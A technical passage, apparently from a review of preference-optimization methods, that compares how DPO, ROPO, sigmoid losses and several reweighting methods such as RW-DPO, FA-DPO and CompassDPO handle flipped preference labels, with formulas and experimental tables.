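With $s = \sigma(-g)$, the part after the fraction is $(1+\alpha)s - \alpha s^2$, which is largest at $s = (1+\alpha)/(2\alpha)$, provided $\alpha$ is above 1. Its value there is $(1+\alpha)^2/(4\alpha)$, so multiplying by the fraction makes the peak weight exactly 1. As the policy's disagreement with the label grows, $s$ approaches 1 and the weight approaches $4\alpha/(1+\alpha)^2$.

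Liang and colleagues tried $\alpha = 6$, 14 and 30, which put this floor at about 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. They chose 14 because it worked best without added label flips. With $\alpha = 14$, ROPO's weight peaks at a margin of −0.14. The weight falls as disagreement grows beyond that point, but it never reaches zero, so it isn't strictly redescending.

The following table gives each pair's weight relative to its weight at the start of training, with $\alpha = 14$ for ROPO.

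| Confidence $m$ | DPO, clean | DPO, flipped | ROPO, clean | ROPO, flipped | Sigmoid, clean or flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 1.46 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 1.76 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.09 | 1.91 | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 1.99 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.03 |

ROPO's weight ratio is

$$\frac{w(-m)}{w(m)} = e^m\,\frac{1+\alpha+e^m}{1+(1+\alpha)\,e^m}.$$

At a confidence of 2, the ratio is about 1.5, compared with 7.4 for DPO. If 20% of pairs are flipped, they then get 27% of the total weight instead of 65%. For large $m$, the ratio approaches $e^m/15$, so it still grows without limit, but the confidence must be about 2.7 higher to reach the same ratio as DPO.

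The proof of noise tolerance covers only the sigmoid term, since the DPO term breaks the symmetry the proof relies on. ROPO's optimum therefore still depends on the flip rate, but less than DPO's does. In the model with one shared direction and 20% flips, ROPO training stops at a margin of 3.8, compared with 1.39 for DPO. On the Long and Servedio dataset with 20% flips, ROPO also ranks all three groups correctly at its optimum.

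The next table shows the probability that each loss would assign to the better response with unlimited data, if the policy could set each pair's margin independently.

| True probability $P^*$ | Flip rate | DPO | ROPO | Sigmoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 20% | 0.56 | 0.81 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0% | 0.90 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 20% | 0.74 | 0.97 | 1 |

ROPO thus avoids complete certainty, but it greatly exaggerates weak preferences. On clean labels, it turns a preference of 60% into one of 88%.

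### The loss as a filter

ROPO also uses the loss to identify and remove pairs that look mislabeled. Theorem 3.5 shows that, under the sigmoid loss, flipped pairs have higher losses than clean ones whenever the policy's probabilities are within 50 percentage points of their optimal values. For DPO, that margin was only four points in the earlier example with weak preferences and 30% flips.

The comparison overstates the sigmoid loss's advantage. Both losses fall as the margin rises, so for any given policy they put the pairs in the same order. The sigmoid loss has a wider tolerance only because its optimum is complete certainty in the correct label, which is 50 points from indifference. A policy within 50 points of that optimum already ranks every pair correctly, and the DPO loss would separate the pairs just as well with such a policy. Any advantage in filtering must therefore come from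 training a better policy, not from a better score.

### Experiments with the loss alone

Nishimori and colleagues first tested symmetric losses on pairs of handwritten digits. They set each image's reward to the digit it showed and used the Bradley–Terry model to label the pairs. They trained a small image network as a reward model on 10,000 pairs for 100 epochs, then measured how often it picked the larger digit in new pairs.

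| Loss | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (as in DPO) | 89.8% | 73.9% | 58.3% |
| Straight-line | 77.7% | 74.0% | 61.6% |
| Sigmoid | 91.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Ramp | 92.2% | 86.8% | 70.8% |

When labels were flipped, the sigmoid and ramp losses did much better than the logistic loss, but their accuracy still fell by more than 20 points at a 40% flip rate. With unlimited data, it shouldn't have fallen at all. The network had 100 passes over the same labels, so it could memorize many of them, and noise tolerance doesn't prevent that.

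In the language-model experiments, the researchers trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for one epoch on 20,000 pairs from Anthropic HH or UltraFeedback. For ROPO, they used only the loss, with $\alpha = 14$, not the rest of the method. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each model's response was more helpful than a reference response. Each figure is the average win rate over ten rounds of sampling.

| Dataset | Loss | No added flips | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | 40% flipped |
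|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | DPO | 84.5% | 81.8% | 81.5% | 79.6% |
| Anthropic HH | ROPO | 86.3% | 83.6% | 82.8% | 81.2% |
| Anthropic HH | Sigmoid | 85.8% | 84.4% | 83.9% | 82.1% |
| Anthropic HH | Ramp | 85.5% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 79.7% |
| UltraFeedback | DPO | 60.3% | 58.3% | 57.0% | 55.5% |
| UltraFeedback | ROPO | 62.9% | 62.9% | 61.0% | 58.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Sigmoid | 63.3% | 63.5% | 62.8% | 60.7% |
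| UltraFeedback | Ramp | 61.2% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 59.5% |

The sigmoid loss beat DPO in every column. On UltraFeedback, its lead grew from 3.0 points without added flips to 5.2 points with 40% flipped, so more than half of the final lead was there before any flipping. Errors in the original labels could explain the early lead, but the shared settings could too. Every method used the same learning rate and $\beta$ of 0.1, which may suit some losses better than others. The significance tests appear to cover only the sampling of responses, not differences between training runs.

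These results give little support for keeping the DPO term. Without added flips, where the DPO term should help most, the mixture did half a point better than the pure sigmoid loss on Anthropic HH and slightly worse on UltraFeedback. With added flips, the pure sigmoid loss did better on both datasets.

The paper also compares its losses with cDPO and rDPO, which did no better than DPO with flipped labels, but its printed formulas for both contain errors. The cDPO formula swaps the two coefficients, as the ROPO preprint does, and this is presumably another misprint. The rDPO formula has a sign error that turns it into label smoothing. If the code had the same error, the comparison didn't test rDPO.

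### How much of ROPO's gain comes from its loss

The full ROPO method alternates between training and filtering. It drops the 20% of pairs with the highest loss and then generates new responses to the discarded prompts, so that the information in them isn't lost. An ablation in the latest preprint isolates the loss from these steps, for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback with the same evaluation as in the earlier DPO results:

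| Training | No added flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.60% | 86.21% | 82.67% |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.19% | 87.58% | 86.34% |

Liang and colleagues label the second row of their ablation only with the symbol for the sigmoid term. The last row is the full method, which suggests that the rows add one component at a time. The second row's run therefore most likely used the mixture with DPO.

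The loss alone scored 1.4 points higher than DPO with 20% of the pairs flipped and 3.7 points higher with 40% flipped. Each win rate comes from 805 prompts and has a standard error of slightly more than one point, so the gain at 20% could be chance. Without added flips, the loss scored 1.4 points lower than DPO, but that DPO score is the one taken from *zephyr-7b-beta*.

The first version of the paper has no filtering or new responses, so its results also show the effect of the loss alone. The gains are larger there but vary between datasets. On TL;DR, with GPT-J-6B (an older open model), the mixture's win rate over the model before preference training fell from 82.3% without added flips to 71.2% with 40% flipped, while DPO's fell from 73.2% to 46.7%. On Anthropic HH, with the smaller Pythia-2.8B, added flips hardly affected either loss. DPO's win rate was 58.3% without them and 59.2% at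 40%, and the mixture's was 61.9% and 60.4%.

The judge was Qwen-Max, another language model. Human annotators who compared the two TL;DR models on 100 prompts also preferred the mixture, in 71% of cases with no added flips and 80% with 40% of the labels flipped. Some of the other baselines in this version gave erratic results, though. IPO with label smoothing rose from 52.9% to 71.9% on TL;DR when the researchers flipped 10% of the labels. That jump points to poor tuning or large differences between runs, and either could also have inflated the mixture's lead.

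In the same version, Liang and colleagues also trained with the sigmoid loss alone. It beat the best baseline in most settings, and adding the DPO loss improved the results further. Nishimori and colleagues found no consistent benefit from adding the DPO loss, so its value may depend on the model, the data or the tuning.

Liang and colleagues report in the published 2025 version that the full method outperforms all baselines under random flips and four more practical types of noise, by a margin that grows with the noise rate. This lead includes the effects of the filter and the new responses, so it doesn't measure the contribution of the loss alone.

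The filter alone probably removes only a small part of the noise. If 34% of the pairs it removed were flipped, as in the earlier measurement of the pairs with the highest DPO loss, it would lower the flip rate only from 20% to 16.5%. If 40% of all labels were flipped, the flip rate would still be 25% after filtering, even if every pair the filter removed was flipped.

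## Telling a flipped pair from a hard but correct one

The sigmoid loss and ROPO lower a pair's weight when the policy strongly contradicts its label. The main objection is that the policy can also strongly contradict a correct label when the pair is hard to fit, and such pairs may be the most useful for training.

Every margin starts at zero, and a pair's own gradient pushes its margin up. A pair can reach a margin of −2 only if updates from other pairs push it down more than its own updates push it up. A large negative margin therefore means the label disagrees with what the policy has learned from the rest of the data. Flipped labels disagree in this way, and so do correct labels on pairs that are exceptions to a common pattern.

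Suppose annotators usually prefer the longer answer, and rightly so. In five pairs, the user asked for a one-word reply and the annotator correctly chose the shorter answer. In five others, the longer answer was better but the annotator clicked on the shorter one by mistake. The recorded winner is the shorter answer in all ten pairs, so a policy that has learned to favor length might give them all a margin of −2.

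| Loss | Weight at the start | Each flipped pair at $g = -2$ | Each correct exception at $g = -2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Sigmoid | 0.25 | 0.105 | 0.105 |

The ten pairs keep 42% of their starting weight under the sigmoid loss, whereas under DPO their weight rises by about three quarters. Any weight that depends only on the margin will be the same for the five exceptions as for the five flipped pairs.

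A policy that can detect requests for one-word replies could learn both rankings, but only if the exceptions keep enough weight during training. Whether down-weighting helps therefore depends on how many of the strongly contradicted labels are wrong. Liang and colleagues found that injected flips made up about 34% of the pairs with the highest loss. Unless many of the other labels in that group were already wrong, down-weighting the group would suppress more correct labels than wrong ones.

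### What a single label can reveal

Even knowing the true rewards wouldn't fully solve this problem. Luo and colleagues consider a judge who knows the true reward gap $d$ between two responses and must decide whether a single label was flipped. The best rule is to call the label flipped if it favors the lower-reward response. When half of all labels are flipped, this rule is wrong with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$, which is 27% for a gap of 1 and 12% for a gap of 2. The rule makes these errors because annotators under Bradley–Terry sometimes prefer the lower-reward response without any flip.

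When fewer labels are flipped, a label that favors the lower-reward response is more likely to be genuine. At a flip rate of 20%, only 40% of such labels are flipped when the reward gap is 1, and 65% when it is 2. These shares match DPO's flipped shares at confidences of 1 and 2 because the formula is the same.

Luo and colleagues guarantee that the judge finds every flip in a large dataset of $n$ pairs only when every reward gap exceeds $\ln n$, which is about 10 for 20,000 pairs. The average margins in the published Hugging Face runs were about 4 or less. A policy in training is also at a disadvantage compared with this judge because it has only its own estimates of the gaps.

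### Errors that confirm themselves

Down-weighting can do more damage than DPO's weighting when most labels on one kind of pair are wrong. Suppose that 60 of 100 similar pairs favor the worse response, perhaps because annotators share a bias. DPO stops at a margin of about 0.41 in favor of the worse response, where each of the 40 correct labels still has a weight of 0.6. The sigmoid loss keeps increasing that margin without limit, and by a margin of 5 each correct label has a weight of only 0.0066.

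The difference matters if developers notice the problem, add 40 correct labels and resume training, so that there are now 80 correct labels and 60 wrong ones. Under DPO, the net pull toward the right ranking is $80 \times 0.6 - 60 \times 0.4 = 24$, so the policy soon switches to the right ranking. Under the sigmoid loss, the net pull is $20 \times 0.0066 \approx 0.13$, compared with 5 for a policy that starts from zero margins. Restarting from the reference policy would avoid the problem but would require a new training run.

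Luo and colleagues simulated flips tied to an unrelated feature and found that their method, which corrects labels the fit contradicts, helped when flips were rare but not when they were common. At a flip rate of 10%, it reduced the angle between the fitted and true directions from 16 to 14 degrees. At 40%, the angle was about 58 degrees for DPO and 59 for their method, and no other method they tried recovered the true direction. A fit that has learned the annotators' bias presumably contradicts many correct labels.

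### Evidence on both sides

*FocalPO* (2025) proposes lowering the weight of misranked pairs even without assuming that their labels are wrong. It adapts the focal loss from computer vision, which makes a model concentrate on hard examples, and turns it around so that training concentrates on pairs the policy already ranks correctly. With $p = \sigma(g)$, the loss and its weight are

$$\ell(g) = -p^{\gamma}\log p, \qquad w(g) = p^{\gamma}(1-p)(1+\gamma\log p).$$

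Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives DPO. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the weight falls from 0.88 to 0.56 at a margin of −2 but hardly changes at +2, so the ratio of the two weights drops from 7.4 to 4.8. With $\gamma = 1$, the weight is negative below a margin of about −0.54, so training pushes the policy further away from the label. All ten pairs in the example would then have a weight of −0.12, which helps with the flipped pairs but harms training on the exceptions.

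An ablation in *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* supports down-weighting more directly. The researchers multiplied each pair's DPO loss by $\sigma(g)$. If they treated this factor as a constant in each update, as in their main method, the resulting weight equals that of the sigmoid loss. They trained Llama-2-7B on data in which some pairs had been randomly flipped, and GPT-5.1 compared its responses with those of a DPO model on 800 prompts. The loss percentages below are calculated from the reported scores, and the remaining comparisons were ties.

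| Dataset | Flip rate | Won against DPO | Lost against DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR | 20% | 55% | 11% |
| TL;DR | 30% | 62% | 9% |
| TL;DR | 40% | 49% | 13% |
| Anthropic HH | 20% | 63% | 18% |
| Anthropic HH | 30% | 64% | 15% |
| Anthropic HH | 40% | 38% | 18% |

The fixed weight performed clearly better at every flip rate. The paper's main experiments all added flips, so they don't test the case without added flips, where losing hard but correct pairs should matter most.

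However, Liu and colleagues found that too much down-weighting can hurt performance. Their method, CompassDPO, limits the influence of the pairs with the highest loss in each batch. On Pythia-2.8B, performance improved as they strengthened the limit, stayed level over a broad range and then fell. They attribute the fall to the loss of useful gradients from hard pairs. This is plausible, but they didn't check it by separating hard pairs from mislabeled ones.

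Hard correct pairs can make up much of a dataset. In Long and Servedio's three-group dataset, every label is correct, yet the policy ranks half of the pairs wrongly after the first update. The margins of these pairs are only slightly negative, so the sigmoid loss keeps them near full weight until the policy learns to rank them correctly. Down-weighting is a risk mainly for correct pairs whose margins become strongly negative.

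### Waiting for a trained policy

If the margin can't separate the flipped pairs among the ten from the hard but correct ones, a method has to use other information or limit the harm from its mistakes. The simplest option is to wait until the margins are informative before using them, but not so long that the policy memorizes the flipped labels.

Redescending losses start to down-weight pairs only after a short delay, because every pair starts with a large weight. The delay ends as soon as the margins grow, whether or not the policy has learned the right pattern. RW-DPO (Luo et al.) runs plain DPO for the first 7% of updates before it starts reweighting.

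It gives each pair a reliability $a$ between 0 and 1 and uses the loss

$$\ell(g) = -\log\big[a\,\sigma(g) + (1-a)\,\sigma(-g)\big].$$

This is the non-convex likelihood that Ray Chowdhury and colleagues chose not to use, except that each pair has its own flip probability, $1-a$. A pair with $a = 1$ has the same effect as in DPO, one with $a = 0.5$ has no effect, and one with $a < 0.5$ pushes the model toward the response labeled as rejected.

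RW-DPO chooses the reliability $a$ by minimizing the loss plus a penalty for moving $a$ away from 1. It first scales each margin, dividing it by a robust estimate of the spread among the 2,000 most recent margins. In the language-model experiments, a pair keeps full reliability unless its scaled margin is below −0.85. Below that, the reliability falls, but never under 0.54, so RW-DPO doesn't reverse any pair. Even a moderate reduction in $a$, from 1 to 0.72, cuts the gradient weight at a margin of −2 from 0.88 to 0.14.

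Luo and colleagues tested the method in the UltraFeedback experiment described earlier. The win rates below are against DPO trained on unflipped labels. Accuracy is the share of unflipped test pairs that the policy ranks correctly. The last column is the share of the total reduction in reliability that fell on flipped pairs.

| Flip rate | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, RW-DPO | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, RW-DPO | Correction on flipped pairs |
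|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% | 66.7% | 65.1% | – |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% | 65.5% | 64.3% | 26% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% | 64.8% | 63.4% | 43% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% | 65.3% | 61.2% | 51% |

RW-DPO's win rate doesn't fall as the flip rate rises, and the method lowers the reliability of flipped pairs about two to three times as often as chance would predict. But at a flip rate of 20%, it lowered the reliability of about 1,200 flipped pairs and 1,800 pairs the researchers hadn't flipped, and left more than two thirds of the flipped pairs at full reliability.

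Accuracy is 1.6 points lower without added flips and 4.1 points lower at 30% flips. If the objection is right, accuracy should fall, because a policy that discounts hard correct pairs should get worse at ranking similar ones. However, accuracy and win rate diverged throughout this experiment. At 30% flips, cDPO had the highest accuracy of all methods, 66.9%, and the lowest win rate, 29.9%.

A comparison with PLC-DPO, another recent method, makes it less clear where RW-DPO's gain comes from. PLC-DPO mixes each pair's loss with the loss for the reversed label, in a proportion that depends on the margin. Luo and colleagues found that its corrections fell on flipped pairs no more often than chance, yet its average win rate with flipped labels was 54.0%, compared with 54.1% for RW-DPO. They calculated the corrections from the final model, so the targeting may have been better earlier in training.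 If it wasn't, finding the flipped pairs can't be the main reason for the high win rates. Both methods also beat DPO when no flips were added to the data.

The simulations are more favorable to selective correction. When only pairs with a true reward gap of at least 3.5 could be flipped, RW-DPO flagged 95% of the flips and less than 1% of the clean pairs. With a minimum gap of 1.5, it flagged 70% of the flips. These simulations used a linear model of the correct form, so the fitted margins were much more reliable than a language model's.

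More training also seems to improve detection. The share of flagged pairs that were really flipped rose from 17–42% after one epoch to 24–50% after two, depending on the flip rate. But the one-epoch runs appear to have used a looser threshold, which alone would lower their share.

### A flip probability from the pair's features

RW-DPO would still give all ten example pairs the same reliability if it met them at the same point in training. *When Human Preferences Flip* proposes a method that could separate them. FA-DPO (flipping-aware DPO) uses the same loss as RW-DPO but predicts each pair's flip probability $\varepsilon_i$ by logistic regression on features of the pair. The features are the lengths of the responses, their log-probabilities and their implicit rewards, combined so that swapping the two responses changes nothing. The gradient weight is

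$$w(g) = \frac{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,\sigma(g)}{(1-2\varepsilon_i)\,\sigma(g) + \varepsilon_i}\;\sigma(-g).$$

The weight equals DPO's at $\varepsilon_i = 0$, is zero at $\varepsilon_i = 0.5$ and is negative above that. If the regression gave the five exceptions a flip probability of 0.1 and the five flipped pairs 0.8, their weights at a margin of −2 would be 0.43 and −0.09. The exceptions would keep about half of their DPO weight, and the flipped pairs would move the policy weakly toward the correct preference. If the policy had already fitted a flipped pair's wrong label to a margin of +2, the weight would be −0.23, so training would undo the memorization.

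To choose which pairs to flip, the researchers scored each pair with a logistic model on the same kind of features and flipped those that scored above a threshold. They then restricted FA-DPO's regression to the length features, so that it wouldn't exactly match the model used to choose the flips. The results below are for Pythia-1B and show accuracy on unflipped test pairs and win rates against the model before preference training.

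| Dataset | Flip rate | Accuracy, DPO | Accuracy, FA-DPO | Win rate, DPO | Win rate, FA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 0% | 68.2% | 73.1% | 67.0% | 66.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 20% | 58.6% | 69.8% | 56.4% | 66.9% |
| UltraFeedback | 40% | 51.9% | 70.8% | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Golden HH | 0% | 98.9% | 99.6% | 87.0% | 88.7% |
| Golden HH | 20% | 83.5% | 98.1% | 30.0% | 82.9% |
| Golden HH | 40% | 58.6% | 98.8% | 26.9% | 78.6% |

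FA-DPO lost almost no accuracy when 40% of the pairs were flipped, but this test was close to a best case. The flips followed a rule, and a method that learns the rule can recover the original labels, whereas random flips destroy information. On UltraFeedback, the researchers also removed pairs with similar scores before flipping any labels, and those are the pairs where a hard example is most difficult to tell from a mislabeled one.

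FA-DPO trained its flip model for a while before alternating between training the flip model and the policy. In the ablation on Golden HH with 20% of pairs flipped, removing this warm-up lowered accuracy from 96.8–98.6% to 77.0–85.0%.

The features can also cause FA-DPO to reverse correct labels, because it predicts a high flip probability for any kind of pair whose labels regularly contradict the policy. If short answers really are better for a recognizable group of prompts but the policy has learned to prefer long ones, FA-DPO may reverse all the labels in that group. The paper's proofs don't rule this out, because they show only that the policy is right if the flip probabilities are, and that the flip model converges if the policy's probabilities are already correct.

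### Caps and trimming

CompassDPO, first released as wDPO, limits the harm from wrongly guessing that a pair is flipped. It doesn't reverse any labels for the first 30% of training. After that, it takes the few pairs in each batch with the most negative margins and mixes their loss with the loss for the reversed label. This lowers their weight from $\sigma(-g)$ to $\sigma(-g) - u$, where $u$ is the share of the reversed loss. The average of $u$ across the batch stays at or below 0.3. A further step shrinks the gradients of pairs whose loss is still in the top 30% of the batch.

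The default budget is large. In a batch of 32 where the ten example pairs have a margin of −2 and the rest have positive margins, each of the ten would get $u = 0.96$ and a weight of −0.08, so CompassDPO would slightly reverse the five exceptions along with the five flipped pairs. In a batch with more contradicted pairs, the same budget would be shared among all of them.

Liu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B on safety preference pairs with some labels flipped at random. They also tested Dr. DPO, a loss that gives a pair less weight the higher its loss is relative to the rest of the batch. They used GPT-4.1 mini to measure win rates and a safety classifier to identify unsafe responses.

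| Method | Win rate, no added flips | Win rate, 30% flipped | Unsafe, no added flips | Unsafe, 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2% | 41.8% | 57.1% | 69.1% |
| Dr. DPO | 57.4% | 52.9% | 17.0% | 32.0% |
| CompassDPO | 59.9% | 55.1% | 13.0% | 22.1% |

CompassDPO performed best at both flip rates, but its lead over DPO in win rate was larger without added flips (15.7 points) than with 30% (13.3 points). So most of the gain comes from something other than resistance to the injected flips. The original labels may contain many errors, or limiting the largest gradients may also help when labels are correct. In the ablation, shrinking the gradients of high-loss pairs improved results more than mixing in reversed labels did.

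Trim-K, the method from Yang and colleagues, drops the pairs whose gradients would shift most if their labels were flipped. It doesn't use the margin, so the policy's mistakes can't influence which pairs it drops, and the self-confirming errors described above don't arise through the weights. However, Trim-K also drops correct pairs whose responses differ strongly in their features. A softer version keeps them at a reduced weight.

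Yang and colleagues' main test used a log-linear policy on 160,000 pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured the KL divergence from the policy that DPO learns on clean data, so lower is better. When the flips fell on the pairs with the largest shifts, the divergence was 0.155 for DPO, 0.064 for the soft version and 0.018 for Trim-K. Trimming helped much less against an attacker who chose flips to steer the policy toward a particular target. It reduced the divergence from 0.130 to 0.118 in that comparison, where every method included a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. At low flip rates, the bias from trimming and the penalty could outweigh the benefit.

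### Weights learned by a second optimization

Meta-reweighted DPO replaces a fixed rule with a small neural network that outputs each pair's weight. Its inputs are the margin and the sum of the two implicit rewards, which can differ between pairs with the same margin. An outer optimization trains the network. After a trial update of the policy, the method translates prompts into Chinese and back and checks whether the policy still prefers the same response. It then adjusts the network so that updates make these preferences more consistent. The check uses only pairs where the policy gives one response at least a 60% chance of being preferred, and it doesn't use their labels.

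The network learned to give flipped pairs less weight, but the difference was smaller at high flip rates. On TL;DR with 20% of labels flipped, unflipped pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. With 40% flipped, the averages were 0.56 and 0.41. On Anthropic HH with 40% flipped, they were almost equal, at 0.52 and 0.50. These weights multiply the DPO loss, so they apply in addition to DPO's own weighting.

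In the ablation, the learned network won 61% of comparisons with DPO on TL;DR with 40% flips, while the fixed factor $\sigma(g)$ won 49%. On Anthropic HH with 30% flips, the network won 74% and the fixed factor won 64%. In the other four settings, the differences ranged from almost nothing to seven points. Networks trained on correct labels won 58% of comparisons on average, and those trained on consistency won 61%. The researchers suggest that their small set of correct labels may not have represented the whole dataset.

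A policy can be consistent and still wrong. If it always favors the longer response, it will still do so after the prompt has been translated twice. Nothing in the outer optimization penalizes that bias, so this method can also reinforce an error that the labels share.

### Comparisons by other researchers

The papers on RW-DPO, FA-DPO, CompassDPO and meta-reweighted DPO don't test one another's methods. Luo and colleagues list FA-DPO among the alternatives but don't run it. The results above for these four methods come from the researchers who proposed them.

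Other researchers have tested some of the older methods. Dr. DPO came second to CompassDPO in Liu and colleagues' experiments, and it beat DPO in the paper on meta-reweighting. Luo and colleagues ran PLC-DPO with its released settings and confirmed that it does well under random flips. ROPO's results in *When Human Preferences Flip* are mixed. With 40% of labels flipped according to the pair's features, it won 49% of comparisons on Golden HH, while DPO won 27%. But with Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback, it won 50% and DPO won 56%.

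Results for the same baseline also vary too much to compare methods across papers. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, cDPO had a win rate of 66% and DPO had 56% with Pythia-1B on UltraFeedback when 20% of pairs were flipped. In the meta-reweighting experiments on TL;DR at the same flip rate, cDPO beat DPO in 14% of comparisons and lost in 36%.
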